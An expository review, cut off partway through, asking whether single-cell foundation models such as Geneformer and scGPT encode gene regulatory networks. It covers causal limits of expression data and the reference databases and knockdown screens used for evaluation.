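# Can gene regulation be read out of single-cell foundation models? Evidence from probes and sparse features

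## Genes, single-cell data and the models trained on it

Single-cell foundation models are large neural networks, usually transformers (the architecture also used in language models), trained without labels on the gene expression of millions of individual cells. During training, researchers hide part of a cell's expression record and adjust the network until it predicts the hidden part well from the rest. Because genes control one another, the network might learn which genes control which. If it does, and if researchers can extract this information, biologists could get with less effort what they now assemble through slow laboratory work, often one regulator at a time.

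Researchers disagree about how far gene regulation can be read out of these models. Most of the studies examine two of them, Geneformer and scGPT. Geneformer's developers write in its official documentation that training resulted in "encoding network hierarchy in the attention weights of the model". Attention weights are the numbers that set how strongly one gene's entry influences another's inside the model. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported in *scGPT* that scGPT's attention weights pick out known targets of particular regulators. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, examined the internals of both models and found plenty of organised biology, but very little that tracks which regulator controls which gene.

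### Regulation and co-expression

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell can copy into RNA. For most of the genes discussed here, the cell then uses the RNA as a template for a protein. This process is called gene expression, and the term is also used more loosely for the amount of RNA a gene produces. Nearly all cells in a body carry the same genes, so a neuron differs from a liver cell mainly in which genes it expresses and how strongly.

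Much of that difference comes from transcription factors (TFs), proteins that bind DNA and raise (activate) or lower (repress) the expression of other genes, called their targets. For example, the TF GATA1, which developing red blood cells need, activates the gene KLF1 and represses GATA2, a related gene that is active in blood stem cells.

Regulation can be direct or indirect. GATA1 regulates KLF1 directly, by binding DNA at that gene. KLF1 is also a TF and activates HBB, the gene for one of the protein chains in haemoglobin, so GATA1 affects HBB indirectly through KLF1. GATA1 also binds DNA near HBB, so both routes exist. An experimenter who switches off GATA1 and finds less HBB RNA cannot tell from that result alone which route caused the drop.

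A gene regulatory network is the set of directed links from regulators to the genes they control in a given kind of cell. The links vary between kinds of cell because a transcription factor can act on a gene only where the cell makes that factor, the proteins it works with are present, and the DNA around the gene is accessible rather than tightly packed. For example, a T cell carries the HBB gene but makes almost no GATA1, so the link from GATA1 to HBB is inactive. There is therefore no single human network to recover, and a model that has learned gene regulation should represent links that change with the input cell.

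Co-expression is a weaker relation than regulation. It is a statistical association between the expression levels of two genes, whatever its cause. GATA1 and HBB are co-expressed, and GATA1 regulates HBB. HBB and HBA1, which encode different chains of haemoglobin, are also co-expressed, but they share regulators and neither regulates the other. In a blood sample that mixes cell types, almost any two genes typical of red cells will correlate because both have high expression in those cells and near-zero expression in the rest. Co-expression also has no direction, whereas a regulatory link runs from the TF to its target.

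### What single-cell RNA sequencing measures

Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules it detects from each gene in each cell. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a matrix of these counts, with a row for each cell and a column for each gene. In the protocols the paper discusses, a molecular tag ensures that each RNA molecule is counted at most once. Public databases now hold such data for more than 100 million cells. The example below has six columns and invented counts, whereas a real matrix has tens of thousands of columns.

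| Cell | ACTB | HBB | KLF1 | GATA1 | GATA2 | CD3E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (red-cell precursor) | 42 | 180 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (red-cell precursor) | 20 | 95 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (blood stem cell) | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 (T cell) | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

ACTB is a housekeeping gene, which nearly all cells express heavily, and CD3E is typical of T cells. Most of the other entries are zeros, as in real data, but zeros can have different causes. Cells 2 and 4 both have a GATA1 count of 0. Cell 4 is a T cell, and T cells hardly express the gene. Cell 2 is a red-cell precursor full of HBB, and it very probably did contain GATA1 RNA, but the method captures only some of a cell's molecules and happened to miss these.

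This noise most affects genes with low counts, including many TFs. Counts of two and zero can differ by chance alone, but a difference between 180 and 95 is probably real. TFs, whose regulatory links researchers want to find, are therefore often the worst-measured genes in the table. The counts also measure RNA, whereas TFs act as proteins.

Sequencing depth, the total count per cell, varies for technical reasons. Cell 2 has about half the total of cell 1, and analysts normally correct for this before comparing the two. Batches, or groups of cells from different experiments or laboratories, also differ in ways unrelated to biology.

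### How scGPT encodes a cell

A transformer represents each token in its input as a vector, a list of numbers. The tokens are words or pieces of words in a language model, and genes in scGPT and Geneformer. Unlike the words in a text, the genes in a cell have no order, and each has a level rather than being simply present or absent. The two models handle this level differently.

Cui and colleagues trained scGPT on 33 million human cells from samples without disease. During pretraining, the first stage of training, scGPT discards genes with zero counts, which leaves four genes in cell 1 of the table. It looks up a learned vector for each remaining gene's name. It then sorts the genes by count into equal-sized bins, numbered from lowest to highest, and replaces each count with its bin number. With four bins, GATA1 would get 1, KLF1 2, ACTB 3 and HBB 4. The released model uses 50 bins, according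 to *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models* (Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues, 2025). scGPT computes the bins separately for each cell, so the top bin always contains that cell's most highly expressed genes, whatever the sequencing depth.

A small network turns the bin number into a second vector, and scGPT adds the vectors together:

input for gene *j* = name vector(*j*) + value vector(*j*) + condition vector(*j*)

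The condition vector contains extra information, such as whether an experimenter has perturbed the gene. An additional token at the front, CLS, comes to summarize the whole cell.

For training, scGPT hides the values of a random share of the genes. The names stay. If the hidden value is KLF1's, the model has to estimate KLF1's bin from the levels of HBB, ACTB and GATA1. A restriction on attention lets the calculation for a hidden gene draw on the genes with known values and on the gene itself, but never on other hidden genes. The error to minimise is the average squared difference between predicted and actual bins over the set *U* of hidden genes:

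L = (1/|*U*|) × Σ (predicted bin − actual bin)²

The model then repeats the task with the cell summary from the first pass as an added input, and training minimises the sum of the two errors. scGPT generates a whole expression profile in rounds, starting with the values it predicts most confidently. Cui and colleagues point out that a cell has no next gene, so despite its name the model does not predict one as a language model predicts a next word.

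### How Geneformer encodes a cell

Geneformer represents a cell as an ordered list of gene names, without their expression values. To order the genes, the current version divides each gene's expression in the cell by the median of that gene's non-zero expression values across the training data, then sorts the genes by the result (Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*).

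Suppose the medians are 30 for ACTB, 40 for HBB and 1 for both KLF1 and GATA1. Dividing cell 1's counts by these medians gives 1.4 for ACTB, 4.5 for HBB, 3 for KLF1 and 2 for GATA1, so the model receives the list HBB, KLF1, GATA1, ACTB. ACTB is second by raw count but last in this list, because 42 molecules is not unusual for ACTB, while three is a lot for KLF1. The scaling lowers the rank of housekeeping genes and raises the rank of TFs in cells where TF counts are high for their own range, which makes it a sensible choice for studying regulators.

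The list draws on a vocabulary of 20,271 protein-coding genes and holds up to 4,096 of them, enough to cover 93% of the training cells completely. Undetected genes are left out, but Chen and colleagues argue that the model can still learn from their absence, much as a language model can learn that a sentence is positive partly from its lack of negative words. According to the review *Single-Cell Whole-Transcriptome Detection Expands the Observable RNA Space for AI Virtual-Cell Models*, a drawback of ranking is that it plays down absolute abundance, zero expression and effects that depend on dosage.

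That limitation seems most relevant to repression. A repressed target moves down the list or drops off it, and then the input does not distinguish a gene that is off from one the sequencing missed. scGPT's pretraining also leaves out the zeros, which creates a similar gap. Keeping the zeros can cause a different problem. According to the survey *Foundation models in omics research*, models that predict expression values with a squared-error loss can end up predicting zero nearly everywhere, because so much of the data is zero.

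To train Geneformer, Chen and colleagues hide 15% of the genes in each list and have the model predict them. If KLF1 is hidden in the list HBB, KLF1, GATA1, ACTB, the model has to pick it from 20,271 candidates. Geneformer predicts a missing gene whose approximate level is known from its position, whereas scGPT predicts the missing level of a known gene.

According to the *Geneformer* model card, the developers' description of the released models, Geneformer V2 was trained with masked prediction on about 104 million cells. Kendiukhov's study uses Geneformer V2-316M, but its comparison table wrongly lists the objective as next-token prediction and the training data as about 30 million cells, which is the figure for the first version. The objective affects how attention should be read. A model that predicts the next gene in a ranked list can use only genes higher in the list, so influence runs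 one way, whereas in Geneformer any gene can influence any other. The errors do not affect Kendiukhov's measurements, which come from the internal activity of the released model.

Kedzierska and colleagues tested how well scGPT and the first version of Geneformer perform their own training tasks. Without its cell summary, scGPT did worse than a baseline that always predicts the mean. The summary improved its predictions only marginally, and overall scGPT did not beat the baseline. Geneformer's predicted ranks had a median correlation of 0.56 with the true ranks. Chen and colleagues later trained a newer Geneformer on only a tenth of the new data and compared it with a rule that always names the gene most common at the hidden rank. The rule almost never found the right gene, and Geneformer did significantly better, especially in cells with many detected genes. The scGPT result is somewhat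 discouraging, because a model that fails at its training task is unlikely to contain a regulatory map. But success would be only weak evidence of such a map, because neither training objective includes any information about which gene controls which, and co-expression alone can help a great deal in predicting what is hidden.

The choice of training cells also matters when interpreting results. Geneformer's developers excluded cancer cells and immortalised cell lines, and scGPT's developers kept only cells from samples without disease. Kendiukhov ran Geneformer on K562, a leukaemia cell line, because a very large experiment that switched off genes one at a time used that line. Cui and colleagues also used K562 data for their attention analysis, but they first trained scGPT further on those data. A weak result in K562 could be partly due to the lack of similar cells in a model's original training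 data.

### The versions that later sections use

In the table below, width is the length of the vector the model keeps for each gene. Heads are attention calculations that run in parallel within a layer.

| | Geneformer V1-10M | Geneformer V2-316M | scGPT whole-human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| Width | 256 | 1,152 | 512 |
| Heads per layer | 4 | 18 | 8 |
| Training cells | about 30 million | about 104 million | 33 million |
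| Input | up to 2,048 ranked genes | up to 4,096 ranked genes | genes with binned values |
| Prediction | gene at a hidden rank | gene at a hidden rank | value of a named gene |

The large version of Geneformer has about thirty times as many parameters as the small one, so results for one may not hold for the other. *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, a 2026 study of attention weights, uses the small version to compare models and the large one for its layer-by-layer analyses.

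Newer models include TranscriptFormer, STATE, scConcept and scPRINT, which was trained on 50 million cells for use in predicting gene networks.

### Ways of looking inside

**Attention weights.** In an attention layer, genes exchange information. The layer computes three vectors for every gene: a query, a key and a value. It compares one gene's query with all the keys, converts the results into positive weights that sum to 1, and uses the weights to average the values. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing bioinformatics with language models*, give the standard formula:

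Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V stack the vectors of all the genes, d is the length of a key, and softmax is the conversion into weights. For each cell, every head produces a square table of weights with a row and a column for each gene, giving 96 tables in scGPT and 324 in Geneformer V2-316M. The weight from gene A to gene B can differ from the weight from B to A, so a table resembles a directed network, and researchers have used the weights as edge scores, numbers meant to rank how likely one gene is to regulate another. A large weight shows only that, in that head, one gene's vector contributed heavily to the update of another's.

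A transformer keeps one vector for each input gene, and every layer adds to it. This running sum is called the **residual stream**. In Geneformer V2-316M, it consists of 1,152 numbers per gene, which researchers can record after each of the 18 layers. The vector for GATA1 initially encodes the gene's identity and its position in the list, and successive layers add information from the other genes in the cell.

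The same gene therefore has a different vector in each cell. To get a single vector per gene and layer, *Residual-stream geometry of single-cell foundation models* (2026) samples 256 cells per tissue and averages scGPT's vectors over those in which the gene occurs. For Geneformer, the same study uses the input-layer vectors, which are fixed for each gene regardless of cell type. In *General-purpose pre-trained large cellular models for single-cell transcriptomics*, Bian, Chen and colleagues (2024) call vectors that vary between cells contextual and fixed ones data-independent.

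A **probe** is a small classifier or similarity measure that researchers apply to a model's internal vectors to test what information the vectors contain. For example, researchers could train a classifier to predict from the vectors of two genes, such as GATA1 and KLF1, whether a reference database lists the first as a regulator of the second. The model stays unchanged. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information in some usable form, but not that the model relies on it.

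**Fine-tuning** means further training all or part of a pretrained model on a smaller set of examples, usually labeled, for a specific task. This often improves predictions but makes it harder to tell where they come from. After fine-tuning on known regulatory links, a correct answer may come from pretraining, the new labels, or both.

**Ablation** means removing or zeroing out a part of the model, such as one attention head, and measuring what gets worse. If a head seems to track regulation but removing it changes nothing, the model probably does not depend on it for the task being tested. A related technique changes the input instead, for instance by deleting GATA1 from a cell's gene list and recording which other genes' vectors change.

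**Sparse autoencoders (SAEs).** An SAE is a second, smaller network that rewrites a vector from the model as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature matches one biological theme, such as cell division, more cleanly than a single number in the original vector does. For each layer of Geneformer V2-316M, Kendiukhov trained a dictionary of 4,608 features, of which the SAE can use only 32 to describe each gene in each cell.

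## What expression data alone can reveal about regulation

Geneformer and scGPT were trained on essentially observational data, meaning cells as researchers found them, with no gene deliberately switched on or off. A probe can find only what a model was able to learn, so its findings are limited by how much any method could learn about regulation from such data. Much of what is known about that limit predates single-cell sequencing.

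### Three genes, two networks

Take three genes, A, B and C, with expression scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. In the chain A → B → C, A regulates B and B regulates C:

B = 0.8 A + noise

C = 0.8 B + noise

The correlation is 0.8 between A and B, 0.8 between B and C, and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 between A and C. Now suppose instead that B regulates both of the others, A ← B → C:

A = 0.8 B + noise

C = 0.8 B + noise

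The correlations are again 0.8, 0.8 and 0.64. If the noise is Gaussian, these three numbers fully determine how the genes vary together, so the two networks generate identical data. Measuring more cells would make the estimated correlations more precise but would not help distinguish the networks. The difference matters in practice because a drug that blocks A would lower C in the chain but not in the common-cause network.

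Statisticians call such networks Markov equivalent. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, developed a graphical test for equivalence. It applies to networks without feedback loops and, in its basic form, assumes that every relevant variable has been measured. Two networks are equivalent exactly when they have the same skeleton (the links without their arrowheads) and the same v-structures. A v-structure consists of two unlinked genes that both regulate a third, as in A → B ← C. Equivalent networks define the same set of probability distributions (*Algebraic implicitization techniques in the graphical models program*, 2026), so the limit applies to a transformer as much as to a correlation table.

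The last two columns below show what happens when an experimenter lowers one gene by one unit.

| Network | A–B | B–C | A–C | Lower A | Lower C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | B −0.8, C −0.64 | no change |
| A ← B → C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | no change | no change |
| A ← B ← C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | no change | B −0.8, A −0.64 |
| A → B ← C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | B −0.6 | B −0.6 |

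Only the collider, in which A and C both regulate B, has a pattern of correlations that distinguishes it from the other structures. A and C are independent across all cells but become associated among cells with the same level of B. For example, if B is high and A is low, C is probably high.

The red-cell genes from the previous section are a harder case. GATA1 activates KLF1, and both act on HBB, so all three pairs are linked. A v-structure needs two unlinked regulators, so this network has none, and expression data alone cannot distinguish the six loop-free ways to draw its arrows. Four of the six can be ruled out because HBB is not a TF, but the other two differ in whether GATA1 regulates KLF1 or the reverse, which we cannot determine from expression data.

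### Ways to break the tie

Interventions are the most direct way to tell the chain from the common cause, provided they target the right gene. Lowering A separates the two, while lowering C does not. *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (2018) generalizes this by adding each intervention to the network as an extra node with an arrow into its target, then comparing skeletons and v-structures again. An intervention on A creates a collider at A under the common cause, because B also points to A, but not under the chain. Perturbing too few genes limits how many links any algorithm can infer, according to *Experimental noise cutoff boosts inferability of transcriptional networks in large-scale gene-deletion studies*.

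Time order can help too, since a change in B cannot cause an earlier change in A. But sequencing captures each cell only once, so analysts guess the order by arranging cells along a presumed path of development, known as pseudotime. The review *Single-cell network biology for resolving cellular heterogeneity in human diseases* notes that different algorithms produce different paths, and that in one benchmark, methods that ignored pseudotime did better.

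Other methods rely on extra assumptions. If the relations between genes are linear and the noise is not Gaussian, the direction of a link can be detectable from the data. Joly-Smith, Talpur and colleagues, in *Exploiting fluctuations in gene expression to detect causal interactions between genes*, use a relation between covariances that random cell-to-cell variation should violate only if one gene affects another. Genetic variants can also help, because a person's DNA sequence comes before their gene expression, so a variant that alters the expression of gene A acts like a small intervention on A. *Efficient and accurate causal inference with hidden confounders from genome-transcriptome variation data* uses such variants and lists similar measurement error in both genes among its assumptions. If the regulator's measurements are much noisier than the target's, the inferred direction can be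 reversed, which is a real concern here because TFs tend to have low, noisy counts.

### Obstacles in real cells

The equivalence theorem describes a good case, with every variable measured accurately. Single-cell data fall well short of that.

A TF's RNA level is a poor measure of its active protein. *Deep and Probabilistic Models for Gene Regulatory Network Inference* (Skok Gibbs, 2026) explains how the TF's RNA peaks and declines while the protein accumulates. A signal then activates the protein, it binds DNA, and the target's RNA rises only later. A cell sequenced at that point has little of the TF's RNA and plenty of the target's. The protein's activity can also change without any change in its RNA, when the protein is chemically modified or moves into the nucleus.

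The chain shows how much damage this can do. Suppose B's RNA count has a correlation of only 0.5 with B's true activity, while the measurements of A and C are perfect. The measured correlations are then 0.4 for A–B, 0.4 for B–C and still 0.64 for A–C. With the true B held fixed, A and C have no remaining correlation. With the measured B held fixed, they have

(0.64 − 0.4 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.4²) ≈ 0.57

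An analyst would conclude that A and C have a direct link, and that it is the strongest of the three.

Measurement zeros cause a similar error. Dai, Ng and colleagues (2024) prove in *Gene Regulatory Network Inference in the Presence of Dropouts* that, under standard assumptions, such zeros can hide a true independence between genes but cannot create a false one, so the inferred network tends to have too many links. In a chain, cells with a zero count for the middle gene have a range of true levels of it, so its neighbours still vary together among those cells. Statistics alone cannot fill in the zeros. A gene that is on in 50% of cells and missed in 60% of those has the same detection rate, 20%, as a gene that is on in 80% and missed in 75% of those.

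As a simple remedy, Dai and colleagues propose dropping the cells in which B is zero when testing whether A and C are independent given B. This recovers the right independences if, among other things, there are no hidden common causes and each gene's zeros depend only on its own level. It also treats every non-zero count as accurate, which seems optimistic for TFs with counts of one or two. Even if the method recovered every independence correctly, it could not distinguish between networks that imply the same independences.

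Hidden common causes, such as cell type, are probably the worst problem. Suppose A and C average 0 in half the cells and 4 in the other half, with a standard deviation of 1 and no association within either half. Across the whole sample, their correlation is 0.8. Analysts can examine each cell type separately, but cell states vary continuously, and many other causes, such as signals from neighbouring cells, do not appear in the data.

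*Transcriptome data are insufficient to control false discoveries in regulatory network inference* (2024) tested what errors remain after accounting for indirect effects, nonlinear responses and known covariates. It used model-X knockoffs, which give each candidate regulator a synthetic decoy that mimics its correlations with the other candidates but has no link of its own to the target. A regulator is reported only if it predicts the target clearly better than its decoy does. The method also estimates the false discovery rate, the share of reported links that are wrong. When the researchers checked the links against other evidence, including experiments that locate where TFs bind DNA, the rate was higher than estimated. They attribute much of the problem to unmeasured confounding. Some of the excess could come from the reference data, since binding does not always mean regulation, but the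 researchers adjusted for missing entries.

Selective survival can also create associations between genes. If only cells with a high enough total expression of genes A and C survive, the two genes will correlate negatively among the survivors even when they are unrelated. In *Gene Regulatory Network Inference in the Presence of Selection Bias*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) suspect that such selection links the genes AURKA and TOR1AIP1 in leukaemia cells. Perturbing either gene changes the other's expression, though databases list no regulatory link between them. A feedback loop could produce the same pattern, but Luo and colleagues' framework assumes there are no loops. Loops do seem to occur in the leukaemia line K562, where Aguirre, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Gene regulatory network structure informs the distribution of perturbation effects*, found that 2.4% of the gene pairs with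 an effect in one direction also had one in the other.

Regulators can also mask one another. If either of two activators is enough to keep a gene on, and one is always present, the other's level will show no relation to the target's. *Ambiguity in logic-based models of gene regulatory networks* points out a related limit of knock-downs, which reveal only regulators that were active to begin with. For the bacterium *E. coli*, *Inferring the role of transcription factors in regulatory networks* proves that its approach can tell activation from repression for at most 40.8% of the network, even when the wiring is given and every gene is observed.

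Expression data still contain some usable signal. *Inferring the conservative causal core of gene regulatory networks* reports a test in *E. coli* of CLR, a method that looks for unusually strong statistical dependence between genes. CLR predicted 274 links from 152 TFs to 1,146 genes, and 169 of them (62%) were in the reference network. That is far above chance, because known links make up less than 2% of the possible pairs, but CLR missed 2,922 known links. The direction of every predicted link came from the list of TFs. Regulation is likely to be harder to infer in human cells. Petri, Altmann and colleagues warn in *Addressing false discoveries in network inference* that indirect and spurious effects do particular harm in eukaryotes, which include humans.

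*Supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised inference of gene regulatory networks* (Maetschke, Madhamshettiwar and colleagues, 2013) compared methods on simulated data, where the true network is known. Methods that used expression alone had very low accuracy, even though the scoring ignored the direction of links. The exception was a very simple score, applied to knock-out data, that measures how much each gene's expression changes when another gene is removed. The kind of data apparently mattered more than how sophisticated the method was.

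### What masked prediction rewards

Under scGPT's squared-error loss, the best possible prediction is the average value of the hidden gene given the visible ones. For Geneformer, it is the probability of each candidate gene given the rest of the list. Both depend only on the joint distribution of the data. If two regulatory networks generate the same distribution, they have the same best predictor and minimum loss, so a model gains nothing in training by learning which network has the correct directions of regulation.

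For both the chain and the common cause, the best predictions are:

| Hidden gene | Best prediction |
|---|---|
| A | 0.8 B |
| B | 0.49 A + 0.49 C |
| C | 0.8 B |

In the chain, A regulates B and B regulates C, but predicting B from both A and C gives them equal weight. Predicting B from A alone leaves an average squared error of 0.36, and adding C reduces it to 0.22. Training therefore pushes a model to use targets to predict their regulators.

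Masked prediction can still do better than a table of correlations. When A is hidden, the best prediction gives C no weight, even though C has a correlation of 0.64 with A, because B already contains all the information C has about A. With complete and accurate measurements, an ideal predictor would ignore many indirect associations. Most of that advantage disappears with the noisy measurement of B described earlier, because the best prediction of A then puts a weight of 0.57 on C and only 0.17 on B.

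A model can also identify a cell as a red-cell precursor from the visible genes and predict the usual HBB level for that cell type. This cruder method lowers the loss without requiring the model to represent what controls HBB.

The approach has a precedent in GENIE3, a 2010 method that predicts each gene from all the others with an ensemble of decision trees. GENIE3 treats the importance of each input gene as the strength of a possible link (Hegde, Nguyen and Cheng, 2025, *Machine Learning Methods for Gene Regulatory Network Inference*). It came first in a public challenge on simulated networks, so predictive importance can produce a useful ranking. But a gene that helps predict another may be its regulator, its target or neither, and the same ambiguity applies to a transformer trained on the same kind of task.

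### Natural interventions and pooled data

All of this assumes one population with a fixed distribution, but the pretraining data cover many tissues, donors and stages of development. That variety is the best reason to expect more from the models than the theorem seems to allow.

Suppose an outside cause directly raises only A in one tissue. Under the chain, B and C rise too, and the rule that predicts B from A still holds. Under the common cause, B does not change, so the earlier relation between A and B no longer holds. A model trained on many tissues could store separate correlations for each, or it could store one rule for how each gene responds to its regulators and reuse it in every tissue. A shared rule may take less capacity, in which case training could favour something close to the causal network. Disease and mutation would add more natural interventions, and pooling datasets would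 bring together contrasts that no single dataset contains.

The argument is plausible, but the effects of natural interventions are hard to separate. A T cell differs from a red-cell precursor in thousands of genes at once, and the data don't show which difference came first. The training sets also leave out much of the useful variation, since scGPT's contains no diseased samples and Geneformer's contains no cancers, where mutations are often drastic. Neither model receives the donor's DNA sequence, so neither can use genetic variants as known starting points for changes in expression.

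Pooling probably adds less evidence than you would expect from the cell counts. Cosgrove, Gardner and Kolaczyk (2010), in *On the Choice and Number of Microarrays for Transcriptional Regulatory Network Inference*, found substantial dependence between experiments in a large *E. coli* collection. Likewise, a hundred million cells from a much smaller number of donors and laboratories are not a hundred million independent observations. Differences between laboratories also act as another hidden common cause.

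Observational data from one uniform population therefore cannot determine the direction of every link without extra assumptions, however large the model. A model could still learn which genes are close neighbours, or learn directions where the training cells happen to vary in the right way. Aguirre and colleagues conclude from simulated networks that perturbations are critical for finding specific links, while unperturbed cells may be enough to reveal programmes, groups of genes that act together. Whether pretraining reveals more than programmes is an empirical question. In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated cells with a known network. They recovered direct links modestly better than chance, though from a model that had also trained on perturbed cells.

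## How a recovered network is checked against experiments

Expression data from one population cannot show which gene regulates which, so researchers who extract a network from Geneformer or scGPT have to compare it with other kinds of evidence. Because nobody has a complete regulatory network for any human cell type, they use partial references: lists of links from the literature, maps of where TFs bind DNA, databases of related proteins, and experiments that switch genes off. These references differ so much that the same network can look good against one and nearly worthless against another.

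### Lists of known targets

TRRUST is a list of TFs and their reported targets. In *TRRUST v2*, Han, Cho and colleagues (2018) describe building it from article abstracts. Software scored sentences that name a TF and another gene, and curators read the best-scoring ones and kept those that describe regulation of transcription. The human list has 8,444 links from 800 TFs to 2,521 targets, and for 4,866 links it records whether the TF activates or represses the target.

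A pair's absence from TRRUST is very weak evidence that the TF does not regulate the gene. The curators read only about half of the 57,000 candidate sentences for human genes. For mouse genes, about 10% of the lowest-scoring sentences they checked still contained a regulatory link. The average TF in the human list has only 11 targets, and Database Commons, a catalogue of biological databases, lists the last update as May 2017. *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* uses TRRUST as its main reference and states that every entry requires direct experimental evidence as the reason. That seems to overstate the requirement a little, since Han and colleagues describe curators reading abstracts and turning to full articles mainly to identify the species.

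CollecTRI merges twelve sources, including TRRUST, into 43,175 links for 1,186 TFs. To build it, Müller-Dott, Tsirvouli and colleagues also carried over links from mice and rats (*Expanding the coverage of regulons from high-confidence prior knowledge for accurate estimation*, 2023). They recorded a link as activation when they could not determine whether the TF activates or represses its target. They did this for 21,730 links, about half the total, so CollecTRI is a poor test of whether a model can recognise repression.

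DoRothEA combines four kinds of evidence: curated literature, binding experiments, DNA sequences that a TF is known to prefer, and statistical dependence between genes in expression data. It grades each link from A (most confident) to E, as *Robustness and applicability of transcription factor and pathway analysis tools* explains. Checking a co-expression score against the expression-based links is partly circular. *Benchmark and integration of resources for the estimation of human transcription factor* reports that 578 TFs in the collection behind DoRothEA had targets from expression data alone.

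Garcia-Alonso and colleagues also found that curated lists favour well-studied TFs, especially those involved in disease. The TFs supported by the most kinds of evidence tend to be active in nearly all tissues. A model could therefore score well by ranking familiar, widely expressed genes highly. A classifier trained on such lists can also exploit degree bias by learning which genes have many recorded links.

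### Binding maps and protein associations

ChIP-seq shows where a TF sits on the DNA. Experimenters fix proteins in place in the cell, cut up the DNA, use an antibody to pull out the pieces attached to one TF, and sequence those pieces. The result is specific to the cell type and has a clear direction, from the TF to the DNA. But analysts have to decide which gene each binding site belongs to. Garcia-Alonso and colleagues scored genes by their distance from the site and tried keeping the top 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 for each TF, so the number of presumed targets depended largely on the cutoff they chose. Some sites also act on genes far away, so a nearby gene may be the wrong one.

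Even a correctly assigned site may have no effect on the gene's expression, and Garcia-Alonso and colleagues write that this is true of most binding events. Müller-Dott and colleagues tested several collections of TF targets by using changes in each TF's listed targets to infer which TF an experimenter had disrupted. The three ChIP-seq collections did no better than a list with shuffled targets. Garcia-Alonso and colleagues ran similar tests with their own filtering and ranked ChIP-seq second only to curated literature, so how the ChIP-seq data are processed seems to matter a great deal.

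STRING is a database of associations between proteins. In *The STRING database in 2025*, Szklarczyk, Nastou and colleagues (2024) define a functional association as two proteins contributing to a common function. The haemoglobin genes HBB and HBA1 fit this definition, although neither regulates the other. The links in STRING's main network have no direction, do not specify the type of relation, and are based partly on co-expression. A model that has learned only which genes work together should therefore do fairly well against STRING, so a good result would be weak evidence that a model has learned regulation.

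The latest version of STRING, 12.5, has a separate regulatory network with directed links, many of which a language model extracted from the literature. On test documents, 75% of the relations it extracted were correct, and it found 72% of those present. This network suits the question better, but it also includes relations other than gene regulation, such as one protein chemically modifying another. Version 12.5 also adds co-expression evidence from CELLxGENE, the public collection that supplied scPRINT's training cells, so scoring scPRINT against that evidence would partly test it on its own training data. Users can turn co-expression evidence off, and studies that use STRING as a reference should probably do so.

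### Knockdown screens

Experiments that switch genes off come closest to showing cause and effect. In a CRISPR interference (CRISPRi) screen, each cell in a large pool receives a guide molecule that directs a blocking protein to one gene. Single-cell sequencing then identifies the guide in each cell and measures the cell's RNA from other genes. Researchers compare cells that received the same guide to control cells and list the genes whose expression differs.

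Most tests of the models use the Replogle screens, which cover the leukaemia cell line K562 and the immortalised retinal cell line RPE1. *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* uses K562 data with more than 640,000 cells and 2,024 perturbed genes. Its largest K562 comparison covers 280 knockdowns, each paired with 1,999 genes that could respond. Of these 559,720 pairs, 2.8% count as responses, or about 56 genes per knockdown.

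Those 56 genes include both direct and indirect targets. Cells that lack an important gene may also grow more slowly or become stressed, which changes the expression of many genes that have no specific relation to the missing one. The screen correctly identifies all of these changes as effects of the knockdown, but it does not show which are direct.

A lack of response is also hard to interpret. The target may have already been off, its counts may be too low to show a change, or the knockdown may have failed. Müller-Dott and colleagues dropped 519 of the 907 experiments they took from KnockTF, a database of TF knockdowns and knockouts, because the TF's own expression had not fallen enough.

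The definition of a response also matters. *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* scored plain correlation against the K562 screen under 27 combinations of settings, including the size of change that counted as a response, and the AUROC (explained below) ranged from 0.62 to 0.76. Small differences between studies with different settings are therefore not very informative.

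### Two tasks that can disagree

These references support two tasks. In curated-link recovery, an edge score has to rank the regulator-target pairs in a reference database above unlisted pairs. In perturbation-target prediction, it has to identify the genes that change after a given knockdown. The right answers to the two tasks can differ, although researchers sometimes treat success at either as evidence that a model has learned gene regulation.

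| Relation between gene A and gene B | Link in an ideal list of direct targets? | B changes when A is knocked down? |
|---|---|---|
| A activates B, with no backup | yes | yes |
| A activates B, but another TF compensates | yes | hardly |
| A activates a TF that activates B | no | yes |
| B responds to almost any disturbance | no | yes |

The second row describes buffering. Suppose A and a related TF both activate B, and the related TF becomes more active when A is lost. B's expression may then fall by only 5%, too little to count as a response. The link from A to B is real, but ranking B highly does not improve a model's score in perturbation-target prediction.

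The last row can make a poor model look good. Suppose B is a stress gene that changes in 200 of 280 knockdowns. A rule that always predicts a change in B will be right 71% of the time without using any information about the knocked-down gene. Changes are also easier to detect in genes with high or variable expression, so predicting a change in those genes will be right more often too. An edge score is therefore evidence about gene pairs only if it predicts better than a gene-level baseline, which uses only the target's own properties.

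Which task is more useful depends on the purpose. Someone choosing a drug target may care about everything that changes, directly or indirectly. But a claim that a model contains a gene regulatory network is about specific links, and neither task alone is enough to establish it. The most convincing evidence for a single link would be that the regulator binds near the gene and that the gene responds when the regulator is knocked down, both in the same kind of cell.

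### The BEELINE benchmark

Many papers on network inference use BEELINE, a collection of datasets and reference networks. It includes simulated data and seven real single-cell datasets, two human and five mouse. Researchers usually run their methods on the TFs that vary in a dataset plus either the 500 or the 1,000 most variable genes. With 500, the total is between 560 and 1,120 genes, according to *KEGNI*.

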